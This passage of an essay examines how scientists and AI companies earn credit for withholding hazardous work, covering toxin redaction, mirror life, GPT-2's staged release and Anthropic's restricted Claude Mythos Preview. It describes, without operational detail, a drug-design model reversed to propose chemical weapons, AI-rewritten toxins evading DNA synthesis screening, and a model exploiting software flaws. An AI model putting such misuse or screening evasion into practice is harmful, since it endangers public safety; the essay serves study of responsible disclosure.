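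Paul Keim, one of the six who had praised the redaction, reviewed the case in 2015. He still thought the authors had acted responsibly and that the journal had found an effective solution. But he thought the authors could have distributed the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and could have shared the sequence under confidential agreements. To prevent abuse, he suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that the secrecy expire on a set date. He also called it unethical "to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives."

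Arnon's emails suggest that he feared misuse, and they show no sign of rivalry. But a scientist protecting a head start would also have refused Johnson, and a prize committee in 2013 couldn't have told which motive was behind the refusal. The committee could have learned more from whether the scientist let a qualified sceptic test the bacteria than from what the paper left out.

Lewis and colleagues think that secrecy probably did more harm than good. In their view, the worst case was a new terror weapon, not a global catastrophe, and restricting access left fewer groups able to work on a treatment. That is a strong argument against withholding the strain but a much weaker one against withholding the sequence, because a few registered laboratories could have settled the question in private.

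The precedent the six experts hoped for didn't take hold. By April 2014 Arturo Casadevall was complaining that journals handled such papers ad hoc and lacked the expertise to judge them. He and several other editors wanted a national board to advise them. Four years later *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* found that journals faced with gain-of-function papers still almost always published them in full.

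## Warnings in biology, 2022–2025: publishing the risk without the recipe

The virologists and toxin researchers who faced redaction wanted credit for something dangerous they had made or found. Other scientists have earned credit by publishing warnings about a danger, with enough evidence to persuade experts but without the details that would help someone cause harm. A warning in a leading journal counts as a publication, so these scientists don't need a special prize for withholding those details.

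The best-known precedent is a letter that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, and the moratorium and the Asilomar conference followed. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after other biologists objected. In 1971 he had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his research on DNA, not for the letter. He had published the key paper in 1972, so he had secured much of his credit before he asked anyone else to wait.

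### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

In March 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a three-page article by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new drugs. Its software normally lowers a molecule's score for predicted toxicity, but the team made it raise the score instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the model suggested tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic.

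Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not that the new molecules would poison anyone. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press notice from co-author Filippa Lentzos's university, King's College London, presented the article as a "wake-up call" for companies that use such models.

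The authors left out the operational details. In slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins says that Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, reviewed and approved the paper before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal released the article before telling the authors.

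The three-page paper drew a great deal of attention, though few people had heard of the company behind it. Ekins lists a contact with the White House in the month of publication. In June he spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and received an invitation to a workshop held with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The FBI also telephoned, outlets including the *Economist*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC took an interest, and companies and institutes got in touch about collaborations and business ideas. In 2023 the team published a follow-up article with ten recommendations, and the US State Department sponsored a trip by Ekins to Brazil.

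The authors clearly gained from the warning, although invitations and press coverage aren't the same as citations or jobs. Withholding the details doesn't seem to have hurt them. Readers cared that the model could do this at all, and few would have wanted the settings.

Some critics thought the threat was exaggerated. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called it an "unreasonable spectre" because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. Margaret Kosal, who studies such weapons, argued in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that making a predicted chemical and handling it safely take expertise, equipment and materials. This is difficult for known chemical weapons and harder for new ones, whose behaviour nobody has studied.

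The opposite worry is that the article advertised a way to misuse these models. Its main lesson fits in one sentence, so cutting the details did little to contain it. In Bostrom's terms, the authors withheld a data hazard and published an idea hazard, and the press coverage added an attention hazard. The two criticisms partly weaken each other. If Kosal is right about how hard the chemistry is, spreading the idea did little harm, but the warning was also less urgent than the headlines suggested. If the headlines were right about the danger, spreading the idea was much riskier.

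The article was probably worth publishing. Drug companies needed to know about the problem, and anyone who builds these models already knows about the toxicity penalty and could think of reversing it. Ekins is less sure. On his closing slide, he says that publishing led to more engagement on dual-use research, and then asks, "should it have even happened?" He also advises researchers to ask before they start whether they should do the work at all.

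That advice is sensible, but the way the article earned credit works against it. The team had a striking result to report because it ran the model. A chemist who had the same idea in 2021 but decided not to try it would have had no article to publish and would not have received a call from the White House.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some proteins. These last longer in the body, so they might make good drugs, but natural cells can't assemble them and they are hard to make in large quantities. Some scientists therefore proposed building a mirror bacterium to produce them.

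In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) feared that immune systems would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that organisms that eat bacteria would be unable to digest it. If it escaped and found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on a symposium in Japan, they opposed making mirror life unless new data dispelled the concerns.

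These authors had less of a recipe to hold back than Urbina's team, because nobody knows how to make a mirror bacterium. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years for making one and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the signatories: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" They were giving up the work itself. Committees can't normally see that kind of restraint, but these scientists put their names to it in a leading journal.

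Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life or promoted it. The geneticist George Church, for example, had written about it enthusiastically in *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes Church and Regis's hope that mirror organisms would be safe because they wouldn't interact with the rest of life, so industry could use them without worrying about infections. Church had to abandon a view he had defended in print, which many scientists find hard. All the signatories gave up the chance to make the first mirror cell, which would probably have been one of the most famous results in biology.

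It's hard to say how much that chance was worth. The prize was at least a decade away, and people like Szostak and Craig Venter, famous for his work on the human genome, hardly needed it. Researchers can also still work on mirror molecules. The warning would have been a much greater sacrifice for a young scientist who had built a laboratory around making a mirror cell and had to find another subject.

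Recognition came quickly, mostly as official attention. The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on the subject in January 2025, and conferences followed that year in Paris and Manchester. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, which lists these events, refers to "Adamala's recommendations", so the first of the 38 authors is getting much of the credit. The authors also set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has organised international meetings. Its deputy director, James Smith, is one of the signatories, so the warning has also led to at least one job for someone working on the problem.

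Other experts have mostly agreed with the warning. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, applied three questions that they had first developed for gain-of-function research:

1. Does the work address a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat?
2. Have suitable experts carefully discussed its benefits and risks?
3. Can researchers minimise the risks?

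Imperiale and Casadevall think mirror molecules largely pass, but that mirror organisms fail the first question because there may be safer ways to produce mirror proteins. The discussion that the second question requires is under way, and as far as they know, the consensus is that the risks far outweigh any benefits. On the third, they say that even the highest level of laboratory containment isn't reassuring if one escape could threaten human existence, and that such containment would be impractical for a factory. They find it encouraging that this debate, unlike the one over H5N1, began before anyone had done a dangerous experiment.

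Imperiale and Casadevall also point out some gaps in the case. The immune system can respond to some mirror molecules, since the body makes antibodies against those in the outer coats of certain natural bacteria. Mirror microbes might even exist already among the vast majority of microbes that nobody can grow in a laboratory, in which case the rest of life may be able to cope with them. Imperiale and Casadevall have no evidence for this and don't rely on it. According to notes from the British meeting, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being."

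The authors are therefore getting credit for a claim that nobody can fully check now, and that nobody ever will if everyone follows their advice. That seems acceptable here because the argument is public and any biologist can look for mistakes in it. The commitment is also easy to keep while nobody can make a mirror cell. Keeping it will take more restraint when a laboratory is close to succeeding and believes a rival is close too.

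### The Paraphrase Project

Researchers who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Most large suppliers screen each order with software that looks for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a known toxin so that the screening missed it. The team worked only on computers and used predictions to judge whether the rewritten proteins might still work.

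According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the researchers sent test sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed screening. They brought a paper on this to the workshop, where Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, advised them against distributing it. So they used coordinated disclosure, as they would have for a software flaw. They worked on a fix in confidence with DNA companies and others, and in about July 2024 presented the flaw and the fix to an international consortium of more than 40 DNA companies and other organisations. A preprint followed in December 2024, and *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

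In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two, and that the team wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two. But the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Some experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the information, while others said that nobody should ever share it.

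Wittmann's team submitted a version that left out some sensitive details and explained why. Urbina's reviewers had cut details from his paper, but the reviewers at *Science* asked Wittmann's team for some of the details it had withheld. Their request was reasonable, because other scientists can't properly check a screening test without seeing the sequences and the code. The team then had to find a way to satisfy the reviewers without giving the same material to everyone.

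### How the tiered access works

They arranged tiered access, in which vetted applicants can get the sensitive material and everyone else reads the paper without it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the data and runs the scheme.

Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who works at IBBIS, says the authors decided what to lock away by asking whether publishing each item would change the risk at all, given what was already public. They judged that much of the material would not, and the final paper contains a lot that the preprint had left out. People who had signed a set of commitments on the responsible development of AI for protein design told her that even the preprint was more convincing than other papers on the risks, because it included real data. The authors kept the rewritten sequences locked away, along with a version recording which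 ones the screening had caught, and the code.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian says the rules are meant to exclude only a few people. An applicant from a recognisable institution with a reason to want the data should get access, and so should someone with a good explanation for having no institution. Anyone IBBIS refuses gets a list of the reasons and can reply.

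The scheme has no end date, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, to pay for it permanently. If the risk subsides, IBBIS can release the material. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. This is a big improvement on 2012, when American officials promised a secure way to share the H5N1 details but couldn't design one. Sharing was also easier this time, because the people who most need this material build screening software, whereas health agencies in many countries had a claim to the flu data.

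After the dispute over botulinum toxin H, Paul Keim suggested that a neutral third party hold such data. IBBIS is nearly neutral, but one of the paper's authors works there and another author's employer pays for the scheme. The committee may still be fair, but a critic who wanted the data to challenge the paper might prefer a judge with no connection to it. Giving reasons for each refusal helps, although the applicant's reply goes back to IBBIS.

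Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information. The authors got full credit for a paper in *Science*, and extra recognition for the access arrangement. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) cites the arrangement as a model, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) uses the project to argue for stronger screening rules.

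There is much less public evidence about how access has worked since October 2025. Alexanian described it then as a pilot, and said that other groups with hazardous data were already discussing something similar with IBBIS. Researchers are also beginning to report such flaws in a more regular way. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report that a consortium founded in 2024 has handled at least one more case, a study of toxins led by another group, and is setting up a permanent working group. The best test of tiered access is whether independent scientists get the locked material and use it to confirm or correct the published results, and until some do, readers have to take that material largely on trust.

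### Who can use this route

Microsoft could afford to pay two researchers during a long argument about publication and then to fund a data store permanently. A postdoc on a two-year contract would have run out of time before *Science* accepted the paper. Wittmann hopes that the next team, with an example to follow, will need far less than a year and a half, and it probably will. That team will still need someone to hold the data and a journal that agrees to the arrangement.

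Carter and Butchello interviewed a group that had kept its biological model closed without much difficulty, except that this seriously limited its ability to publish. The group found few journals willing to accept results from a closed model. Lewis and colleagues judged in 2018 that existing security approaches in biology were poorly suited to hazardous information. According to a RAND working paper, many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose such information.

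Carter and Butchello suggest that AI developers could make publication easier by publishing a model's code, offering the trained model through a supervised online service, and withholding its weights, the numbers it learned during training. The code contains the developers' new ideas, so a reviewer may be able to judge their contribution from that alone. Releasing the weights as well would give users the whole trained model, and the developers couldn't take it back. Withholding the weights doesn't help if the training data are public and training is cheap, because anyone could then rebuild the model. Carter and Butchello also want funders to give free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, which would reward restraint without waiting for a journal.

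A warning can also do harm if it is published at the wrong time. If Horvitz and Wittmann had distributed their first paper in October 2023, they would have revealed a gap in screening before companies had closed it. By July 2024, a patch was available. The mirror-life paper had no patch to offer, but it was written years before anyone could act on the idea. Urbina's team had neither protection, because other groups already had similar software and nobody could recall it. Their main safeguard was that the chemicals are hard to make.

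Patches also go out of date. James Diggans, a co-author who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, pointed out in October 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old. He said he would like someone to repeat the study every six months. Alexanian expects newer tools to design harmful proteins that look less and less like natural ones, which would make them harder to catch. Readers of the *Science* paper will still learn that rewritten proteins once got past screening, whether or not the screening keeps up.

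A scientist might also find a weakness that someone could exploit today and that nobody knows how to fix. Even a vague warning would be an idea hazard, so she couldn't safely publish one. The responsible choice would be to tell a few people who could work on a defence and otherwise keep quiet, perhaps for years. She would be doing more good than most people who publish warnings, but she would have nothing to put on her CV.

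## AI models held back: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In February 2019 the American AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for nine months, fearing that people would use it to write fake news and spam. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Both companies publicised a powerful model while restricting access to it, and critics accused both of presenting advertising as caution.

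A biologist who publishes a warning may gain citations and invitations. A company can also gain customers, investors and staff, so its motives are harder to judge. During the GPT-2 episode, a student built his own copy of the model, promised to release it, and then changed his mind.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue the text for a page or more, though a good result usually took a few tries. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it adjusts during training, and larger models generally write better.

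OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing. OpenAI released a technical paper and only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions. It called this an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today," and hoped AI researchers would start to discuss when to publish. In May it settled on staged release, releasing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

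| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

A Cornell University survey scored how believable people found the writing of each version of GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the results made the company more inclined to publish the largest version. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters had added 0.65 points, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. By November, then, withholding the largest version protected readers from very little extra persuasiveness.

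Other findings were less reassuring. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a website checked 100,000 genuine articles, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time would flag 5,000 of them as machine-written, while one that was 99.9% accurate would flag 100.

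OpenAI also watched online forums for people planning to misuse the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI found some discussion of misuse but no sign that anyone had built anything. The people involved had little technical skill, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI had created a small attention hazard by explaining its fears. They admitted that they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

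Most of the useful evidence did not depend on releasing GPT-2 in stages. Four outside research groups had signed agreements to study the larger versions privately, and they or OpenAI's staff produced the results on persuasion, propaganda and detection. The public releases mainly showed how ordinary people used the smaller versions, which was mostly for things like autocompleting code, writing poetry and playing games.

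### Why a warning sounds like a boast

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the best account of how researchers reacted, drawing on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, told him that staff had played with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text." Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Cameron said that withholding the model was partly a precaution and "also a symbolic thing," meant to get researchers used to caution before they needed it.

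Competition also played a part. In January 2019 a team at Google published a post about a similar model and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron expected Google to release its work in the normal way and thought OpenAI should "try and frame this" first. If Google had published an equally good model, OpenAI would have had nothing to withhold. A laboratory that wants credit for restraint therefore has to act before its rivals publish, much as one that wants credit for a discovery does.

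The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic specialists in language had reacted largely negatively. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get media attention. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8, so now it was dangerous. The test measures perplexity, roughly the number of words that remain plausible when a model predicts the next one, so lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 17.5 and the previous best model 18.3. Other researchers were annoyed that OpenAI had let journalists try the model before they could.

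Shevlane has a good explanation for the hostility. To justify withholding a model, a laboratory has to say that the model can do something new and powerful, and scientists get credit for the same thing. Many university researchers already thought companies took more than their share of credit, so they took OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a claim to a breakthrough. The same problem arises outside AI. The discoverers of botulinum toxin H got national headlines partly because they said it was too dangerous to describe in full.

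OpenAI may have been seeking publicity, and it was certainly in a position to benefit from it. That year it was moving away from being a nonprofit and raising money, and it briefed journalists before the announcement, which mentioned that it was hiring. But OpenAI had written nearly a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. Cameron told Shevlane that staff had expected a bad reception and "weren't naive about how badly this would pan out", although he said this afterwards.

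OpenAI also wanted to start a public debate, which would have been difficult without publicity, so the press briefings are weak evidence of bad faith. OpenAI's staff were probably both worried about misuse and pleased by the attention.

Apart from the argument about motives, people disagreed about whether withholding GPT-2 did any good. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay addressed to the company, argued that withholding the full model was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. The magazine also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that wider access to AI isn't always good.

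### Who held back, and who didn't

OpenAI couldn't stop others from building a similar model, since its methods were mostly familiar and its training data came from the public web. Several groups still followed OpenAI's example and held back their own models. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 held back out of respect for its colleagues at OpenAI, although it thought they were overemphasising the danger of fake news. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a version more than five times the size of GPT-2 and released only the code. Cameron thought Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity, which would mean OpenAI's warning had made releasing such a model slightly embarrassing.

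Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2, but OpenAI offered them so little that they decided to make their own model. In less than two months they built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, and found that a modified version was good at detecting it. They didn't publish the largest version at first, but gave it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought it was more dangerous to keep such models from researchers than to share them, because nobody would be able to prepare defences.

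Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had also wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get the full model. On 22 August they announced a publicly downloadable copy of the largest version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues said they wanted others to be able to build on it. Google had given them about $500,000 worth of computing, though Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that someone patient could have managed on less than $10,000. He said Google wanted to show how easily its chips could train such models, and asked the students to release theirs quietly. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. Cameron admitted that these copies contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the last version.

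Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it kept models like the largest GPT-2 from malicious people for about four to seven months. The delay might have lasted longer if OpenAI had granted more access, since at least two of the groups that rebuilt GPT-2 did so because they couldn't study the original. Tiered access might have satisfied them, but OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement separately and worried that every extra partner would make a leak more likely.

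In hindsight the danger from GPT-2 was small. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20. He linked to a retrospective by Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy team. Clark compared the decision to withhold the model to a stock trade, where you can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. His comparison seems a fair judgment of the forecast, but a system that rewarded only the people whose fears came true would discourage researchers from withholding work when they were unsure of the danger.

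### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate with no funding at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he said he would release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on it. He had nearly given up because his computers were too small, but Google asked him for feedback on its free computing service and then lent him much more powerful hardware. He estimated that the computing he used was worth about $43,000. He later told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information", and that its secrecy had made copying GPT-2 seem cooler.

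Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2 talked to Leahy for about an hour. They were friendly, and Clark told him more about how governments might use such a model for disinformation. Leahy took this seriously but still intended to release his copy.

Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, the institute that had commissioned the study of Szilard. Shlegeris told him that releasing this model would probably do little harm. But somebody would one day build a truly dangerous AI system, he argued, and by then researchers would need to be used to waiting when one of them had doubts. If Leahy ignored OpenAI's request, he might become famous as the first person to break that norm.

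*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post named after the essay in which Leahy announced his decision, quotes his reasons at length. He stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2, but he had come to think that researchers shouldn't penalise colleagues for raising safety concerns, "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong." He pointed out that a career can depend on being the first to publish, and he wanted delay to become normal.

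His copy was in fact much worse than the original. He had made several beginner's mistakes in testing it, and OpenAI helped him to test it properly. These are the perplexity scores he gave in Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), where lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He had already published his code and a model slightly larger than the second-smallest GPT-2. He thought he knew how to fix the withheld model's faults, and that someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better one. But he had given up very little by withholding the model, at least in terms of safety.

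Some readers of the forum post were suspicious for this reason. One argued that Leahy had written a long essay about the historic importance of his model, then learned that it didn't work, and chosen the ending that made him look best. The post's author replied that Leahy had given serious answers to many comments, including some that were mostly snide, and that his reasons made sense on their own. Leahy agreed in a comment that the gesture was symbolic. The suspicion is hard to rule out, but it doesn't affect Shlegeris's argument, which would apply equally to a useless model.

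A prize committee would have had clear evidence that Leahy had something to withhold, because he had committed himself in public, his code was available, and OpenAI had measured his model. Many scientists who say they destroyed a dangerous result have no such evidence. The committee would still have had to decide whether he deserved a prize for withholding something that only he judged dangerous.

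Leahy got some recognition for not releasing his copy of GPT-2, but he had no paper that anyone could cite. Solaiman and colleagues mention his change of mind in a footnote and thank him for comments on a draft, in the same list as Gokaslan and Cohen, who did release their copy. Forum readers praised Leahy for asking people to argue with him before he acted.

Leahy gained more from making the copy than from withholding it. In 2020 he still had access to Google's computers from the GPT-2 project. EleutherAI, a group known for building language models that anyone can download, says it started when he and some friends wondered how far they could get with those computers. Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have contacted Leahy without the public announcement. A student who had quietly deleted the same model wouldn't have received a call from OpenAI or advice from MIRI. Leahy got their attention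 by threatening to publish, a tactic Szilard had also found effective in 1940.

### Claude Mythos Preview

After GPT-2, most companies stopped publicizing decisions to withhold models. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, an image-recognition model, and learned that people were using it to guide image generators, a use it hadn't expected to matter much. But companies usually tested a model, added safeguards and offered it through a paid online service. A company that does this keeps the weights private, which suits its business as well as its safety policy, so outsiders can learn little about its motives from that choice.

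On 7 April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic reported in its technical report, *System Card* (2026), that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. The company decided against selling general access because attackers could use the same skill as defenders. It had never before published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

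Anthropic gave the model to selected partners through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The aim, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, was to secure important software before comparable tools reached a wider public. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations got access to check important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that protect free software. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

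Anthropic offered far more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

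Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, while the company's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern was that the model could also combine several steps into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

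### The case against Anthropic

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, objected that Anthropic hadn't published error rates. A tool that reports 1,000 flaws changes the field if 900 are real, but mostly wastes the time of the people who check them if only 50 are. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had not said how many of the thousands of flaws it reported anyone had validated, and that 99% of them still needed fixing.

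Anthropic had a good reason to keep most of the flaws secret, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But it could have published the error rate without describing any of them. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the headline figure of thousands. It does less to weaken the claim that the model is dangerous, because the Firefox test counted working attacks and an attacker can tolerate a few failures.

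Other critics thought the announcement was marketing, or that Anthropic limited the release because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve such a large model to everyone. A shortage of capacity would explain the high price and the short list of customers, but so would caution, and both could be true. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much capacity Anthropic had in April and how it used that capacity. Anthropic's published reasons for the limited release don't cover this.

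The announcement also resembled the one for GPT-2. Clark had helped manage that model's release, and Dario Amodei had co-written its announcement. Both later helped found Anthropic. The developer Simon Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, called such announcements "a great way to build buzz" but expected that the caution was justified this time.

Software maintainers were noticing a change too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of Linux, said AI-generated flaw reports had been obvious rubbish until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. The Decoder presents these remarks as independent support for Anthropic, and they suggest that the danger was real. But both men were describing AI tools that people already had. If those tools could find serious flaws, attackers could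 use them too, so withholding one more model would help less.

Better evidence came from tests by people outside the company. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to the institute's December 2026 report. The network was small and weakly defended, so the result doesn't show that the model could have broken into a well-run company. In July HAWK's designers withdrew their signature scheme the day after Anthropic published an attack on it that Mythos Preview had found, even though they had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack.

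Anthropic had said from the start that the restriction would be temporary. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models like Mythos Preview widely available. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was open to anyone by 17 November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first among the models it had tested. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days earlier. On 1 December the UK institute reported that Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the model extra access.

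So the partners had a head start of at most about seven months, close to Shevlane's upper estimate for GPT-2. It was probably more useful this time because they could use it to fix software flaws, whereas there is no similar fix for the public's vulnerability to fake news. But the maintainers of free software had patched only a small fraction of the flaws that Anthropic found in their projects.

### Telling caution from advertising

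The most useful evidence would be a rule written before anyone knew the result. Suppose a company announced in January that it would withhold any model able to break into a certain test network, and in April an outside tester confirmed that its new model had done so. People could then check the decision against the rule. Anthropic has a published policy on dangerous models, but it says the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company used its judgment, and it could have released the model without breaking a promise.

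The cost to the company is also informative, though hard to measure. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, which must have been worth a great deal, and promised $100 million in free use. But it also gained the attention of some of the world's largest companies and planned to charge them when the free credit ran out. Its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A physicist who left a paper with the *Physical Review* in 1940 could also keep using her result, but she had no business that it could speed up.

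It would also help to know what has to happen before the company stops withholding the model. OpenAI said in August 2019 that it planned to release the last version of GPT-2 within a few months unless a partner's findings or signs of misuse changed its mind. It then published the findings, including some unfavourable ones, so outsiders who disagreed with the decision could at least see what it was based on. Anthropic's condition that its safeguards be good enough is sensible, but the company itself judges whether they are.

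Outside testers can settle whether the model is as capable as the company claims, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several, including government organisations, before the announcement. But their tests can't establish why the company held the model back, because evidence that a model is dangerous also helps to sell it. If the UK institute confirms that a model can break into a network, people have more reason to buy it as well as to fear it.

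Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had each held back models or parts of models in 2019 and 2020 because of the risks, with little publicity. Facebook's researchers, for example, kept back a poker program because people could have used it to cheat online. Shevlane couldn't get interviews with the researchers responsible. These decisions are the most convincing as caution, because a company that tells nobody can't be advertising, but hardly anyone has heard of them. A scheme that rewarded companies for restraint would require them to make it public, which would make their motives harder to judge.

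### Credit to the company and credit to the researcher

When a company withholds a model, most of the praise and suspicion goes to the company. The people who built GPT-2 lost very little, because their technical paper came out on the first day with their names on it, and only the larger models were delayed. The policy staff gained a publication, the report on the staged release. It lists its 15 authors in order of contribution, starting with Irene Solaiman, so a hiring committee could see who had contributed most.

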